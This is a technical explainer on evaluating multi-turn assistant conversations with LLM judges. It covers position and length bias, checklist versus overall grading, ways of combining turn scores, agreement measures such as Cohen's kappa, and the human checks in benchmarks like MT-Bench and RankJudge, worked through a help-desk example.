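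Pairwise judging may reveal small differences that separate scores miss. Zheng and colleagues also expected its results to change less when someone replaces the judge model. These advantages are clearest when the judge compares two replies to the same question. Two simulated sessions may start from the same scenario, but the customer soon says different things in each, so the judge ends up comparing replies to different messages.

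*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) compared pairwise judging with separate scoring on 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, who had rated the conversations afterwards. On pairs that matched a very successful conversation with an unsuccessful one, the best pairwise judge chose correctly 91.0% of the time, and the same model's separate scores put 90.3% of the pairs in the right order. On 1,000 pairs with less extreme differences, the figures were 64.8% and 62.8%, while choosing the longer transcript was correct 61.3% of the time. Pairwise judging was therefore only slightly more accurate in these tests, despite the extra text the judge had to read, and two full conversations were too long for some models to read at once. The judges were fairly small models and the conversations were small talk, so a stronger judge might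 do better on support sessions.

### Position bias and judging both orders

Two of the four judges in that experiment chose the first conversation about 90% of the time. This is position bias, a preference for an option because of its place in the prompt. One of the two, Phi-4-Multimodal, was right 50.0% of the time. Züfle and colleagues presented every pair in both orders, so a judge that always chose the first conversation would be right exactly half the time.

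Zheng and colleagues measured position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asking judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for 65% of pairs, favoured the first position in 30% and favoured the second in 5%. Claude-v1 favoured the first in 75%. If a team always put π₁'s session first, a judge with GPT-4's rates would give π₁ a net advantage of 25 percentage points over an equally good rival.

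The usual remedy is to judge each pair twice, swapping the order, and count a win only if the same session wins both times; otherwise the pair is a tie. This doubles the number of judge calls. Choosing the order at random avoids the extra calls. Individual verdicts remain biased, but the advantage of position cancels out on average over many pairs.

Newer judges may need this less, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. The share of verdicts for the first reply exceeded the share for the second by at most 4 percentage points. But the two replies in each test pair were identical, so the judge could call a tie. The judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 also called ties on identical answers, but they showed strong position bias when the answers were only similar.

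Soumik also measured the judges' agreement with human preferences on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. Swapping the order raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement by 4.7 points, but this gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Combining the swap with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised agreement by 7.5 points for Flash and 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4, and both gains remained significant after the correction. The combined method cost about $0.001 per comparison with Flash and $0.015 with Claude. Whole sessions would cost more because they are longer.

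Pointwise judging, in which the judge rates each session separately, avoids the problem. *CIRCLED* (2026), a dataset of image-search dialogues, uses it for this reason. The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human ratings of individual sessions and ranked the four dialogue sources in the same order as people did.

### One grade or a checklist

An overall grade, such as 7 out of 10, leaves the judge to decide what matters and by how much. A checklist asks for a separate verdict on each requirement. *Prosa* (2026), which evaluates models on real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, computes

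score = 100 × (number of "yes" verdicts) / (number of checklist items)

over all its questions. Its judge answers every item for a reply in one call, which is cheaper than sending the conversation again for each item. Some other benchmarks show the judge a checklist but still ask for a single grade, so nobody can tell how much each item counted.

*Prosa*'s formula gives every item equal weight. On a ten-item help-desk checklist, greeting the customer would count as much as fixing the connection, and an assistant that did everything except fix the connection would score 90. A team can give the important items more weight or make them compulsory. A checklist also misses defects that nobody thought to list.

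If the team prefers a grade, it should define each level. In *MT-Bench-101*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 guidelines for each score from 1 to 10, and its agreement with human experts was 87%, compared with 77% without them. The satisfaction benchmark mentioned above also fixes the order of the judge's decisions. The judge first decides whether a reply meets the user's minimum standard. If it does, the judge chooses between 4 and 5; otherwise, it chooses a score from 1 to 3 based on how severe the defects are.

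Some qualities are harder to grade than others. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents that talk with a simulated user, the judge and human annotators agreed fairly well on whether a dialogue sounded natural (κ = 0.70) but less on whether it was coherent (κ = 0.51). Judging coherence requires following the logic of the whole dialogue. The persona study found low agreement on two of its dimensions and stopped using them as numerical scores. That seems better than averaging them into a total, where unreliable scores are hard to notice.

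A judge's single pass/fail verdict on a whole session can be reliable. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) compared judges with 12 annotators on 37 conversations. GPT-5's pass/fail verdicts had an F1 score of 0.97, against 0.94 for people compared with one another. F1 penalizes both false alarms and misses, but it can be high just because one verdict is much more common, and 37 conversations is a small sample.

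### Scores for turns and scores for sessions

Turn scores help a team find where a session went wrong, but they can be a poor guide to whether it succeeded. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found this in 3,400 simulated dialogues with 17 models, reported in *Enjoy Your Talk*. At every turn, each model had to identify the user's unstated intent. After the last turn, a judge read the transcript and decided whether the model had helped the user reach their goal. On one set of users, Seed-2.0-Lite identified the intent in 7.7% of turns but completed 88.6% of the goals, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified it in 79.9% of turns and completed 78.1% of the goals.

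Session scores also changed less when Gong and colleagues regraded 46 dialogues with a different judge. On a 100-point scale, the average turn-based scores for empathy and two other qualities fell by 11 to 13 points, while the session-level satisfaction score fell by 1.8. Part of that stability may come from a ceiling effect, since 16 of the 17 models had completed at least 95% of goals on one of the two sets of users. Empathy scores fell by 61 points for one model and rose by 31 for another, with each figure based on only about four dialogues. These differences make it hard to accept Gong and colleagues' description of the fall in turn-based scores as a general offset that preserved the models' ranking.

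### Combining turn scores

Suppose two assistants each handle an eight-turn session about an online order, and a judge scores each turn out of 10. Assistant A scores 9 on each of the first seven turns and 1 on the eighth, where it cancels the wrong order. Assistant B scores 7.5 on every turn.

Mean: A = (7 × 9 + 1)/8 = 8.0, B = 7.5

Minimum: A = 1, B = 7.5

A has the higher mean, but B has the higher minimum. Most customers would probably prefer B, because seven pleasant replies don't make up for a cancelled order. A bad turn also lowers the mean less as a session gets longer. With eight more turns scored 9, A's mean would rise to 8.5 even though the order was still cancelled.

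Bai and colleagues tested the minimum and the mean of the turn scores against experts' ratings of 100 dialogues. Agreement with the experts was 87% for the minimum and 75% for the mean. These dialogues favour the minimum because they averaged only three turns, each closely tied to the last, so one bad reply can spoil the whole exchange.

The minimum also has faults. If A noticed its mistake and restored the order in a ninth turn, its score would still be 1. With the minimum, the judge's errors also accumulate over a session. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 3% of good replies, independently at each turn. It would find a failure in 17% of flawless six-turn sessions and 24% of flawless nine-turn ones. If π₁'s extra questions make its sessions longer, the minimum will lower its scores even when every question is sensible.

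Scoring only the last turn would catch A's mistake only because the mistake came last. If A had cancelled the order in the third turn and carried on cheerfully, it would have scored 9. Last-turn scoring makes sense when the last reply contains the finished product, such as the final draft of a letter. Scoring the whole transcript lets the judge consider both a mistake and its repair, but the team can't see how the judge weighed them, and the judge may miss the mistake altogether.

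The choice between mean and minimum affects absolute scores more than rankings. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit that uses the minimum over turns by default, compares the two on an instruction-following test. Switching from means to minimums, both within and across turns, cut Qwen3-Max's score from 81.7% to 47.5% and GLM-5's from 52.6% to 7.1%, but the order of the models changed little. With pass/fail scores, the mean is the share of requests that succeed, and the minimum shows whether all of them did. In *ToolTurns*, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 69.6% of requests but completed all three requests in only 39.8% of dialogues. The two measures ranked the nine models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97.

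### Dialogue quality or task completion

In *ToolTurns*, what the judge scored seems to have mattered far more than how the scores were combined, since the quality and completion rankings had a correlation of 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest quality score but the second-lowest completion rate, at 56.3%. GLM-5.2 ranked second on completion and seventh on quality.

The quality score is a weighted average of correctness, consistency, relevance, efficiency and adaptability. A short, coherent and well-written session can earn most of the available marks without giving the user what they asked for. Efficiency contributed most to the differences between models, and GPT-5.4-mini did best on it. It made the fewest tool calls of any model, 3.6 per dialogue, and gave up on the request in 6.9% of its final answers. One of its dialogues scored 0.925 out of 1 for quality despite failing all three requests.

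The same judge model produced both measures, so neither is a real user outcome. But completion is closer to what the help desk logs, so the team should ask the judge for one yes/no verdict per session on whether the problem was solved. The judge should see the full transcript, the tool results and, where there is a scenario, the true fault. The team can then compare the share of "yes" verdicts directly with π₀'s 62%. Checklist items and turn scores are still worth collecting to diagnose failures, but averaging them into the verdict could give a polite session a good score even if the user's connection is still broken.

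## Checking the judge against people: multi-turn benchmarks and their results

The judge has now given the help-desk team a yes/no verdict on every session. Before relying on those verdicts, the team should have people grade some of the same sessions without seeing the judge's verdicts, then measure how well the two sets of grades match. Some common measures of agreement can make a poor judge look good.

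### Ways of measuring agreement

In an invented example, human reviewers read 100 sessions and fail 10 of them for giving the customer wrong advice. The judge fails 2 of those 10 and passes the other 98 sessions.

| | Judge fails | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers fail | 2 | 8 |
| Reviewers pass | 0 | 90 |

Raw agreement is the share of sessions that get the same verdict from the judge and from people, here (2 + 90)/100, or 92%. But a program that passed every session without reading it would have scored 90%.

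Cohen's κ corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reviewers pass 90% of sessions and the judge passes 98%. By chance, they would both pass a session 0.90 × 0.98 = 88.2% of the time and both fail it 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2% of the time, for a total of 88.4%. So

κ = (0.92 − 0.884) / (1 − 0.884) = 0.31.

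The program that passes everything would have a κ of 0.

Recall is the share of real defects that the judge catches, which here is 2 out of 10, or 20%. This is the most alarming of the three figures for a team that wants to know how often its assistant gives wrong advice, because the rate based on the judge's labels would be 2% instead of 10%.

κ also depends on how common failures are. If the reviewers had failed 50 sessions and the judge had caught 42 of them with no false alarms, raw agreement would again be 92%, but κ would be 0.84. Two benchmarks with different failure rates can therefore report different κ values for judges that make the same number of mistakes.

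When grades are on a scale, researchers often use a weighted κ, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. With quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the gap between two grades, so a gap of two steps counts four times as much as a gap of one.

In pairwise judging, evaluators must also decide how to count ties. They can treat "tie" as a third answer, so that a judge disagrees with a person if one calls a tie and the other prefers a side, or they can drop every comparison in which either called a tie. Dropping ties usually produces a much higher agreement rate because it removes the close calls.

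All these measures compare verdicts on individual sessions or pairs. If the team only wants to rank several assistants, it can average each assistant's scores and compare the judge's ranking with the human one. Spearman's rank correlation, when no ranks are tied, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of assistants and d is the difference between an assistant's two ranks. Suppose people rank five versions of the help-desk assistant and the judge gets the same order except that it swaps the best two. Then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, although the judge has picked the wrong version to release. Kendall's τ, another common measure, is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Here it is 0.8.

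A judge can rank assistants well while grading individual sessions badly, because errors that affect every assistant equally cancel out when their average scores are compared. High correlations over a few assistants are also weak evidence, since a random ordering would match the human order one time in 24 with four assistants, and half the time with only π₀ and π₁.

The team needs to know how often people agree with one another to interpret any of these figures. If two reviewers give the same pass/fail verdict on 80% of sessions, a judge's agreement with them can average at most 90%, because it can match only one of them on the other 20%. That limit is above 80%, so a judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with one another may still have room to improve.

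### What MT-Bench measured

The best-known evidence that a judge can replace human raters comes from MT-Bench (Zheng et al., 2023). It has 80 opening questions, each with one follow-up, spread evenly over eight categories such as writing, mathematics and role-play. Six models answered them, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as an assistant. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes.

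Zheng and colleagues measured agreement both with and without ties. When they included ties, they also counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie if swapping the order of the answers changed it.

| | First turn, with ties | First turn, without ties | Second turn, with ties | Second turn, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% | 67% | 82% |
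| A person and the human majority | 81% | 90% | 83% | 91% |
| Two random judges | 33% | 50% | 33% | 50% |

The familiar claim that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time comes from results that exclude ties. On the first turn, excluding ties leaves 859 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person, which removes about a third of the cases, presumably the harder ones. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people about two-thirds of the time.

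The table also weakens the claim that GPT-4 matched human performance. Zheng and colleagues point out that agreement between individuals is a low standard. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, whereas a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. They therefore use agreement between a person and the human majority as an upper bound. GPT-4 was five or six points below that bound without ties and 15 to 17 points below it with ties.

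GPT-4's agreement with people depended heavily on which models it was comparing, rising from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for models with very different ones. Ranking GPT-4's answers against LLaMA-13B's, for example, is easy. A company comparing two versions of its own assistant is more likely to see agreement near 70%, when chance would give 50%.

The people in the study were not completely independent of the judge. When someone's vote differed from GPT-4's, the website showed them GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. They called it reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their vote 34% of the time, which suggests GPT-4 had noticed things they had missed. But they read these explanations while they still had questions left to vote on, which may have influenced their later votes.

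For a team evaluating whole sessions, the study's greatest limitation is that Zheng and colleagues wrote every follow-up in advance. As in replay, no user reacts to a reply by getting frustrated, supplying a missing fact or giving up. Each conversation also has only two turns, so a mistake in the first answer can affect only one later turn, compared with five in a six-turn help-desk session. People voted on each turn separately, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-4 can judge if a conversation as a whole succeeded.

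### Testing judges on a known flaw

When a judge and a person disagree about a long conversation, either may be wrong. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *RankJudge* by building pairs of conversations in which they already know which one is worse and why.

They gave GPT-5.5 a source document, which was a machine-learning paper, a biomedical text or a company's annual report, and had it write two conversations about the document. One contains a single flaw in a single turn. The flaw belongs to one of seven types:

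- contradicting an earlier statement
- evading the question
- burying the answer in a disorganized reply
- inventing an answer that the document doesn't support
- forgetting an instruction from earlier in the conversation
- failing to ask what an ambiguous question means
- refusing a question that the document answers

The two conversations are separate texts, so a judge can't find the flaw by looking for the one passage that differs. Both conversations put the assistant in a similar situation. For instance, if the flaw is an invented answer, the user in both conversations asks something the document doesn't cover, and the assistant in the better one admits it doesn't know. The prompts require the flawed reply to match the other replies in tone and length.

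GPT-5.5 then checked each pair, this time with the intended flaw given. It looked for unintended flaws, planted flaws that had failed to appear, and any other claims that the document didn't support. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed. Tang and colleagues removed another 118 because the judges had all got them right or all got them wrong, which left 703.

A judge gets credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. For a pair of three-turn conversations and seven flaw types, random guessing would succeed one time in 42. Scoring all three answers separates judges that can identify the flaw from those that happen to pick the better conversation, which scoring the verdict alone can't do.

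Tang and colleagues rated the judges and the pairs on one scale, as if each judge were playing a match against each pair. If θⱼ is the strength of judge j and θ_q the difficulty of pair q, then

P(judge j is right about pair q) = θⱼ / (θⱼ + θ_q).

They converted these strengths to Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of being right by ten. The 21 judges, all models available in May 2026, ranged from 762 for gpt-oss-20b to 1,959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so for a given pair, the top judge's odds of being right were almost a thousand times the bottom judge's. GPT-5.5 came second with 1,867, but it had also written the conversations, and its rank fell when another model wrote them.

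The ranking did not simply follow price or reputation. Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, scored 1,695 and cost $0.0023 per pair, less than a tenth as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7, then the leading model in its family, scored 1,510, below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1,706. Writing more didn't reliably help either, since many mid-ranked judges used 7,000 to 10,000 tokens per pair while the top-ranked judge used about 1,700.

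### Which flaws the judges missed

Unnecessary refusals and invented answers were the easiest flaws for judges to catch. A refusal stands out in a conversation, and a judge with the source document can check a suspicious claim against it. Disorganized replies and failures to ask for clarification were the hardest to catch.

The clarification result matters to the help desk because π₁'s main improvement is asking more diagnostic questions. If a judge has trouble detecting when π₀ should have asked a question and didn't, it will give π₁ too little credit for asking one. The help desk's judge may also have more trouble detecting invented answers than the judges in this test did, unless it can check them against something like line test results or the true fault from the scenario.

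Weak judges tended to name evasion too often. Evasion was the planted flaw in about 17% of the final pairs, but the most extreme judge named it over 40 percentage points more often than that. They also named unnecessary refusal up to 18 points too rarely and missing clarification up to 15 points too rarely. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed within two points of the true share for every type of flaw, which suggests that a good judge can tell the categories apart.

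In one published example, an assistant says it can't determine something that the document plainly states. The weakest judge, gpt-oss-20b, picks the right conversation and turn but labels the refusal an evasion, so it gets no credit. This seems harsh, but it made little difference to the ranking. When Tang and colleagues recomputed the ratings without considering the flaw type, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the original. For the help desk, mislabelling would do most harm when the team is diagnosing failures. If the judge labelled most failures as evasion, the team might rewrite the assistant's prompts to make it more direct, when the actual problem was that it refused questions it could answer.

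Tang and colleagues also tried to improve the eleventh-ranked judge, Claude Opus 4.7, by changing its prompt. After studying its mistakes, they wrote four new prompts. One added hints about the categories, another an explicit comparison of candidate flaws, the third decision rules, and the fourth step-by-step reasoning. None made it as accurate as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 was with the original prompt. They conclude that practitioners would do better to switch judges than to keep adjusting prompts.

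That conclusion is too broad for the evidence, since they tested only one model. Their explanation is that Opus 4.7 sets its own amount of thinking, often too low. They left every judge's thinking at the provider's default, so a higher setting might have helped even though a new prompt did not. Changes to the prompt and procedure have helped other judges, as Soumik found with Claude Sonnet 4. Still, if a few rewrites don't help, trying another judge takes little effort.

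A team should also test its judge in the mode it plans to use. Tang and colleagues had all 21 judges score the conversations in 100 pairs one at a time, from 1 to 10, and compared the resulting ranking of judges with the pairwise ranking on the same pairs. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 and a Kendall correlation of 0.66, so about one in six pairs of judges changed order. The best judge scored the sound conversation more than four points above the flawed one on average, while the gap for the weakest three judges was less than one point. A judge with such a small gap may pick the better conversation in a pair fairly often, but its separate scores will barely distinguish a good conversation from a bad one.

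### How far to trust the planted labels

These results depend on the planted flaw being the only real difference in quality. Tang and colleagues checked 120 of the 703 pairs and removed 17 that were mislabelled or ambiguous. They also removed the 5% of remaining pairs that were hardest for the judges, because they suspected many of those were mislabelled too, which left 652 pairs.

The audit gives some reassurance, but it was not blind, because the auditors could see the intended answer and every judge's verdict and reasoning. Each auditor checked a different set of 20 pairs, so we can't measure how often they would have agreed with one another. The paper is also inconsistent about how the 120 pairs were chosen. The main text describes a uniform random sample, but according to the appendix, the auditors worked through pairs already suspected of being noisy. If the sample was random, the 14%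 error rate would imply about 80 bad pairs among the 583 that nobody checked, more than twice the 34 that the final cut removed. If the auditors looked only at suspicious pairs, the true rate is probably lower.

The ranking of judges seems fairly stable in either case, since putting the hardest 5% back left it almost unchanged, with a correlation of at least 0.997. But RankJudge measures whether a judge can find a flaw that another model planted, and a high rating doesn't establish that the judge would agree with a customer or a support expert about a real session. Real sessions also don't always contain exactly one clearly bounded flaw, and judges may miss more of the defects that arise in production.

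### Human checks in recent benchmarks

Benchmarks that use a judge to score multi-turn conversations often include a small comparison with human grades. These comparisons measure such different things that a "human agreement" figure means little without details of how it was obtained.

*NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) tests only whether a model makes the right kind of conversational move, regardless of whether what it says is true. For example, if a user says "Got it" after an explanation, the model should acknowledge this and not repeat the explanation. A judge sorts the reply into one of several types of move, and fixed rules determine which types pass.

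| Benchmark | What the judge decides | Human comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NC-Bench* | Whether one reply is an acceptable kind of move | One annotator | κ = 0.90 |
| *Audio MultiChallenge* | Whether one reply meets one checklist item | 1,712 grades | κ = 0.77 to 0.87, depending on the judge |
| *ToolTurns* | Whether the agent completed one request | Size not reported | κ = 0.68 |
| *ToolTurns* | Five aspects of dialogue quality, on five levels | Size not reported | Weighted κ = 0.53 |

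*Audio MultiChallenge* gives the clearest account of its sample. People graded replies to 452 conversations against 1,712 written requirements, and six model judges graded the same replies. The best judge, o4-mini, had a macro F1 of 0.937. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding passes and one for finding failures, so a judge can't score well by passing everything. The judge with 92% raw agreement in the invented example at the start of this section would have a macro F1 of only 0.65. The paper's introduction reports 93% agreement, which appears to be this macro F1 and not raw agreement.

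High agreement on items doesn't guarantee equally high agreement on conversations. In this benchmark, a reply passes only if it meets all its requirements, about four on average. If a judge and a person disagreed on 5% of items, and the disagreements were independent, about 19% of replies would have at least one disputed item. Many of these disputes would change the final verdict, though not all, because a reply that fails one requirement fails regardless of the others.

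The *ToolTurns* figures are harder to interpret because the paper gives neither the number of dialogues nor the number of annotators. Its blind human study of 120 pairs compared two versions of the simulated user's messages and did not test the judge. The judge passed about 62% of requests across the nine agents. If the annotators passed a similar share, chance agreement would be 53%, and a κ of 0.68 would mean actual agreement of about 85%, or disagreement on roughly one request in seven. The two best agents are only 1.7 points apart, so their ranking is trustworthy only if the judge makes similar mistakes on both.

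In some benchmarks, people check a model's labels instead of producing their own. Tang and colleagues name MEDAL, a 2026 benchmark of multilingual dialogues, as the closest earlier work to theirs. GPT-4.1 labels MEDAL's dialogues, and people then curate the final set. Curation can remove obvious mistakes, but people who begin with a model's label may accept a doubtful one they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

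### Why narrow questions produce more agreement

In the table, agreement falls as the question becomes broader. The benchmarks used different judges, conversations and statistics, so no two rows form a controlled comparison. The two *ToolTurns* rows come closest because they used the same judge model, but one κ is for a yes/no answer and the other for a five-level scale.

A narrow question leaves a grader with less to judge. For the *Audio MultiChallenge* item "avoids mentioning leather products", a grader only has to check the reply for leather products. The person who wrote the item has already read the conversation, found what the user wanted to avoid and decided that it matters. That preparation probably accounts for much of the rise in agreement in MultiChallenge, the earlier text benchmark, when judges received a specific question.

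Someone grading overall quality has to do all of that and also decide how much each strength and weakness counts. Two people can notice the same things about a session and still grade it differently. If one cares most that the assistant found the fault and the other cares most that it took nine turns, a judge can't agree strongly with both.

RankJudge provides separate evidence that some qualities are hard to judge, even for a grader who knows the answer. The checking model rejected 130 of 174 planted cases of disorganization for failing to follow the plan, but none of the 171 planted refusals. An assistant either refuses or doesn't, whereas disorganization is a matter of degree. In one surviving pair, both replies make the same three corrections to a user's mistaken claim about a paper. One begins with the correction the user most needs, while the other begins with a detail about training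 settings and reaches the main point halfway through. Reasonable readers could disagree about whether the second ordering is a flaw or just makes the reply slightly worse.

People had a similar problem with clarifying questions. Of the 17 pairs the auditors removed, 11 involved a failure to ask for clarification. Whether a question is ambiguous enough to need clarification is often debatable. The help desk can avoid some of this disagreement by asking its graders something more specific, such as whether the assistant knew which devices were affected before it proposed a fix.

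A judge can have a κ of 0.9 on a checklist's items and still overlook a serious problem that nobody thought to list. It is therefore worth also asking reviewers to judge the whole session before they see the checklist. If reviewers keep failing sessions that pass every item, the checklist is missing something.

### Why agreement may not carry over to the candidate

An agreement figure measures how well the judge agrees with people on the sessions they graded. The help desk's π₀ sessions are the most convenient to grade because they are already in the log, but the team wants to use the judge on π₁.

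A judge's agreement with people can change even if its behaviour doesn't. The judge discussed earlier catches 20% of bad sessions and never fails a good one. When π₀ fails 10 sessions in 100, the judge reports 2 failures, so its pass rate is 8 points too high and it agrees with people on 92% of sessions. If π₁ fails 30 in 100, the judge reports 6, so its pass rate is 24 points too high and agreement falls to 76%. The judge still ranks the two policies correctly, but it shows a gap of 4 points where the real one is 20. A team that had seen only the 92% agreement figure might decide that the 4-point gap was too small to matter.

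The judge may also make new kinds of mistakes when a policy behaves differently from the agents people have graded. In one *ToolTurns* dialogue, a user asks what an 11 a.m. Central Time meeting in late September would be in Pacific Time. The conversion tool wrongly applies the winter offset and returns 8 a.m. Claude Opus 4.8 accounts for daylight saving time and correctly answers 9 a.m. The judge is instructed to check answers against the tool's results, and it fails this one. If people had graded only agents that repeat whatever the tool returns, the judge might have seemed reliable until someone built a better agent. The judge could likewise fail a help-desk candidate that learned to question a faulty line test.

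Published checks rarely cover every system the judge later grades. In *Audio MultiChallenge*, people graded replies from two models, GPT-4o Audio Preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge then graded many others, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which ranked first. The narrow checklist items make it more plausible that the judge's accuracy carries over to these other models, but the human grades don't test this.

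The help desk should therefore have people grade sessions from both policies and report agreement separately for each. At least two reviewers should grade each session independently, so that the team can tell how much of the disagreement comes from the judge. The team should also count the failures the reviewers find, because that number limits how precisely it can estimate recall. If the judge catches 2 of 10 failures, its true recall could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%, with a 95% interval. If it catches 10 of 50, the range narrows to between 11% and 33%, but if one session in ten fails, the team must read about 500 sessions to find 50 failures. Reading only the sessions the judge flagged would take much less time, but the team would not find the failures the judge missed.

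## Length bias and how it builds up over a conversation

A judge's mistakes do the most harm when they depend on something that differs between the two policies. Length is an obvious candidate, because the help desk's new version, π₁, explains its questions and so writes more than π₀. If the judge rewards length itself, π₁ will score higher even if it solves no more problems.

A judge has length bias if it favours longer replies more than the users' own ratings or outcomes justify. Some preference for length can be fair, because longer replies are often better. A customer who has to change a router setting, for example, needs every step, so a reply that leaves out the last one is both shorter and worse. In Züfle and colleagues' small-talk conversations, too, the longer transcript was more often the successful one.

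### Separating length from quality

In a padding test, the team adds words to a reply without adding content, for instance by restating the customer's problem and closing with a paragraph of reassurance. A fair judge should call a tie or prefer the original. In a truncation test, the team cuts a complete reply short so that it loses something useful, and a fair judge should prefer the complete one. The team needs both tests because a judge that always picks the longer reply gets a perfect score on the truncation test.

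If editing replies is too much work, the team can collect pairs of replies that people rated equally and count how often the judge prefers the longer one. Without length bias, the figure should be about half. A regression uses all the rated sessions at once:

judge score = a + b × (human rating) + c × (length) + error

Here c is the extra score associated with extra length among sessions with the same human rating. If the rating is too coarse, c is a poor estimate of length bias. For example, if the rating records only whether the fault was fixed, a session that fixes it gets the same rating as one that also explains how to prevent it from recurring. The second session is longer and better, so even a fair judge would produce a positive c. A padding test avoids this problem but covers only the kinds of padding its designers thought to include.

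### How much judges favour length

Soumik ran padding and truncation tests on five judges between April and June 2025. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions in about 64 words each, then expanded the answers to about 178 words without adding facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer reply minus the share for the shorter one, so 0 means no preference. For the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 answers from about 485 words each to about 182.

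| Judge | Padding, plain prompt | Padding, step-by-step reasoning | Padding, combined method | Preferred the complete reply, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

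With the plain prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured padded replies, GPT-4o was neutral and Claude slightly favoured shorter ones. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could be chance. The test was also flawed because the "expanded" reply came out shorter than the original in 16 pairs. Soumik scored each verdict by actual length, so in those pairs the reply counted as longer was the unpadded original.

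Combining a rubric, reasoning and order swap improved Claude's agreement with people but also moved its padding score from −0.12 to +0.14. A team that chose its prompt by agreement alone could therefore choose one that makes the judge more biased toward padding than before.

A judge's preference for formatting can be mistaken for a preference for length, since long replies often contain more headings and bullet points. When Soumik gave judges the same content in plain prose and with markdown formatting, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the formatted version by 0.76 and Claude by 0.68, but GPT-4o by only 0.10. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time. A padding test should therefore keep the formatting the same.

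Soumik's pairs were all single replies. The most direct evidence on multi-turn dialogue comes from *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a test of assistants that hold spoken conversations. Du and colleagues had people and three model judges compare pairs of replies, and counted how often each preferred the one that lasted longer.

| Who compared the replies | Preferred the longer | Preferred the shorter | Gap in points |
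|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5% | 43.5% | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% | 42.9% | 14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% | 48.0% | 4.1 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% | 41.4% | 17.3 |

Du and colleagues conclude that model judges systematically overvalue length, but their results are weak evidence that judges favour length more than people do. They contrast a gap of 17.3 points for model judges with 12.9 for people, but the 17.3 comes from Qwen-Omni-Turbo alone. The 95% interval for people's preference for the longer reply runs from 53.6% to 59.3%, which includes the results for both Qwen-Omni-Turbo and GPT-4o Realtime. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured length less than people did. The comparisons also did not hold the quality of the replies equal, so part of every gap may be a fair preference for fuller answers. The results do show again that judges differ a great deal from one another.

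### Shorter turns and longer sessions

A judge that reads a whole conversation may treat length differently from one that compares two replies. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models as therapists. Each model had a 20-message conversation with each of 50 simulated patients. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored each whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria, one of which covers typical chatbot faults such as repetition and overloaded replies.

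The models wrote more than ten sentences per turn on average. When Pombal and colleagues told them to write fewer than four, the average score across models rose. The lowest scores went up on every criterion, but the highest went down. When the researchers instead extended the conversations from 20 turns to 40, scores fell on every criterion.

The first result rules out a judge that simply scores longer text higher, and Pombal and colleagues conclude that any length bias is not linear. Some length bias is still possible, because the briefer therapists also said different things and the patients responded to them differently. A real improvement in the conversations could have raised the scores more than the shorter length lowered them.

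The drop at 40 turns could also reflect a real decline in the chatbot's performance. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested three models on yes/no factual questions in conversations of different lengths. Length affected the models' accuracy in ways that differed between models and did not show up in single-turn tests. If π₁'s sessions run longer and score lower, the lower scores may be accurate.

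### How a small bias can grow with the number of turns

A judge's preference for longer replies could be too small to matter in one turn but still decide which assistant scores higher over a whole conversation. Suppose a judge scores every turn from two equally good assistants, one of which writes longer replies. In this hypothetical example, the score for the longer reply minus the score for the shorter one is a fixed bias of 0.2 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 at each turn.

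Over T turns, the average difference is still 0.2. If the noise is independent from turn to turn, its standard deviation falls to 1/√T. The probability that the longer assistant wins the session is therefore

P(longer assistant wins) = Φ(0.2 × √T),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Turns | Longer assistant wins, independent noise | Longer assistant wins, noise correlated at 0.3 |
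|---|---|---|
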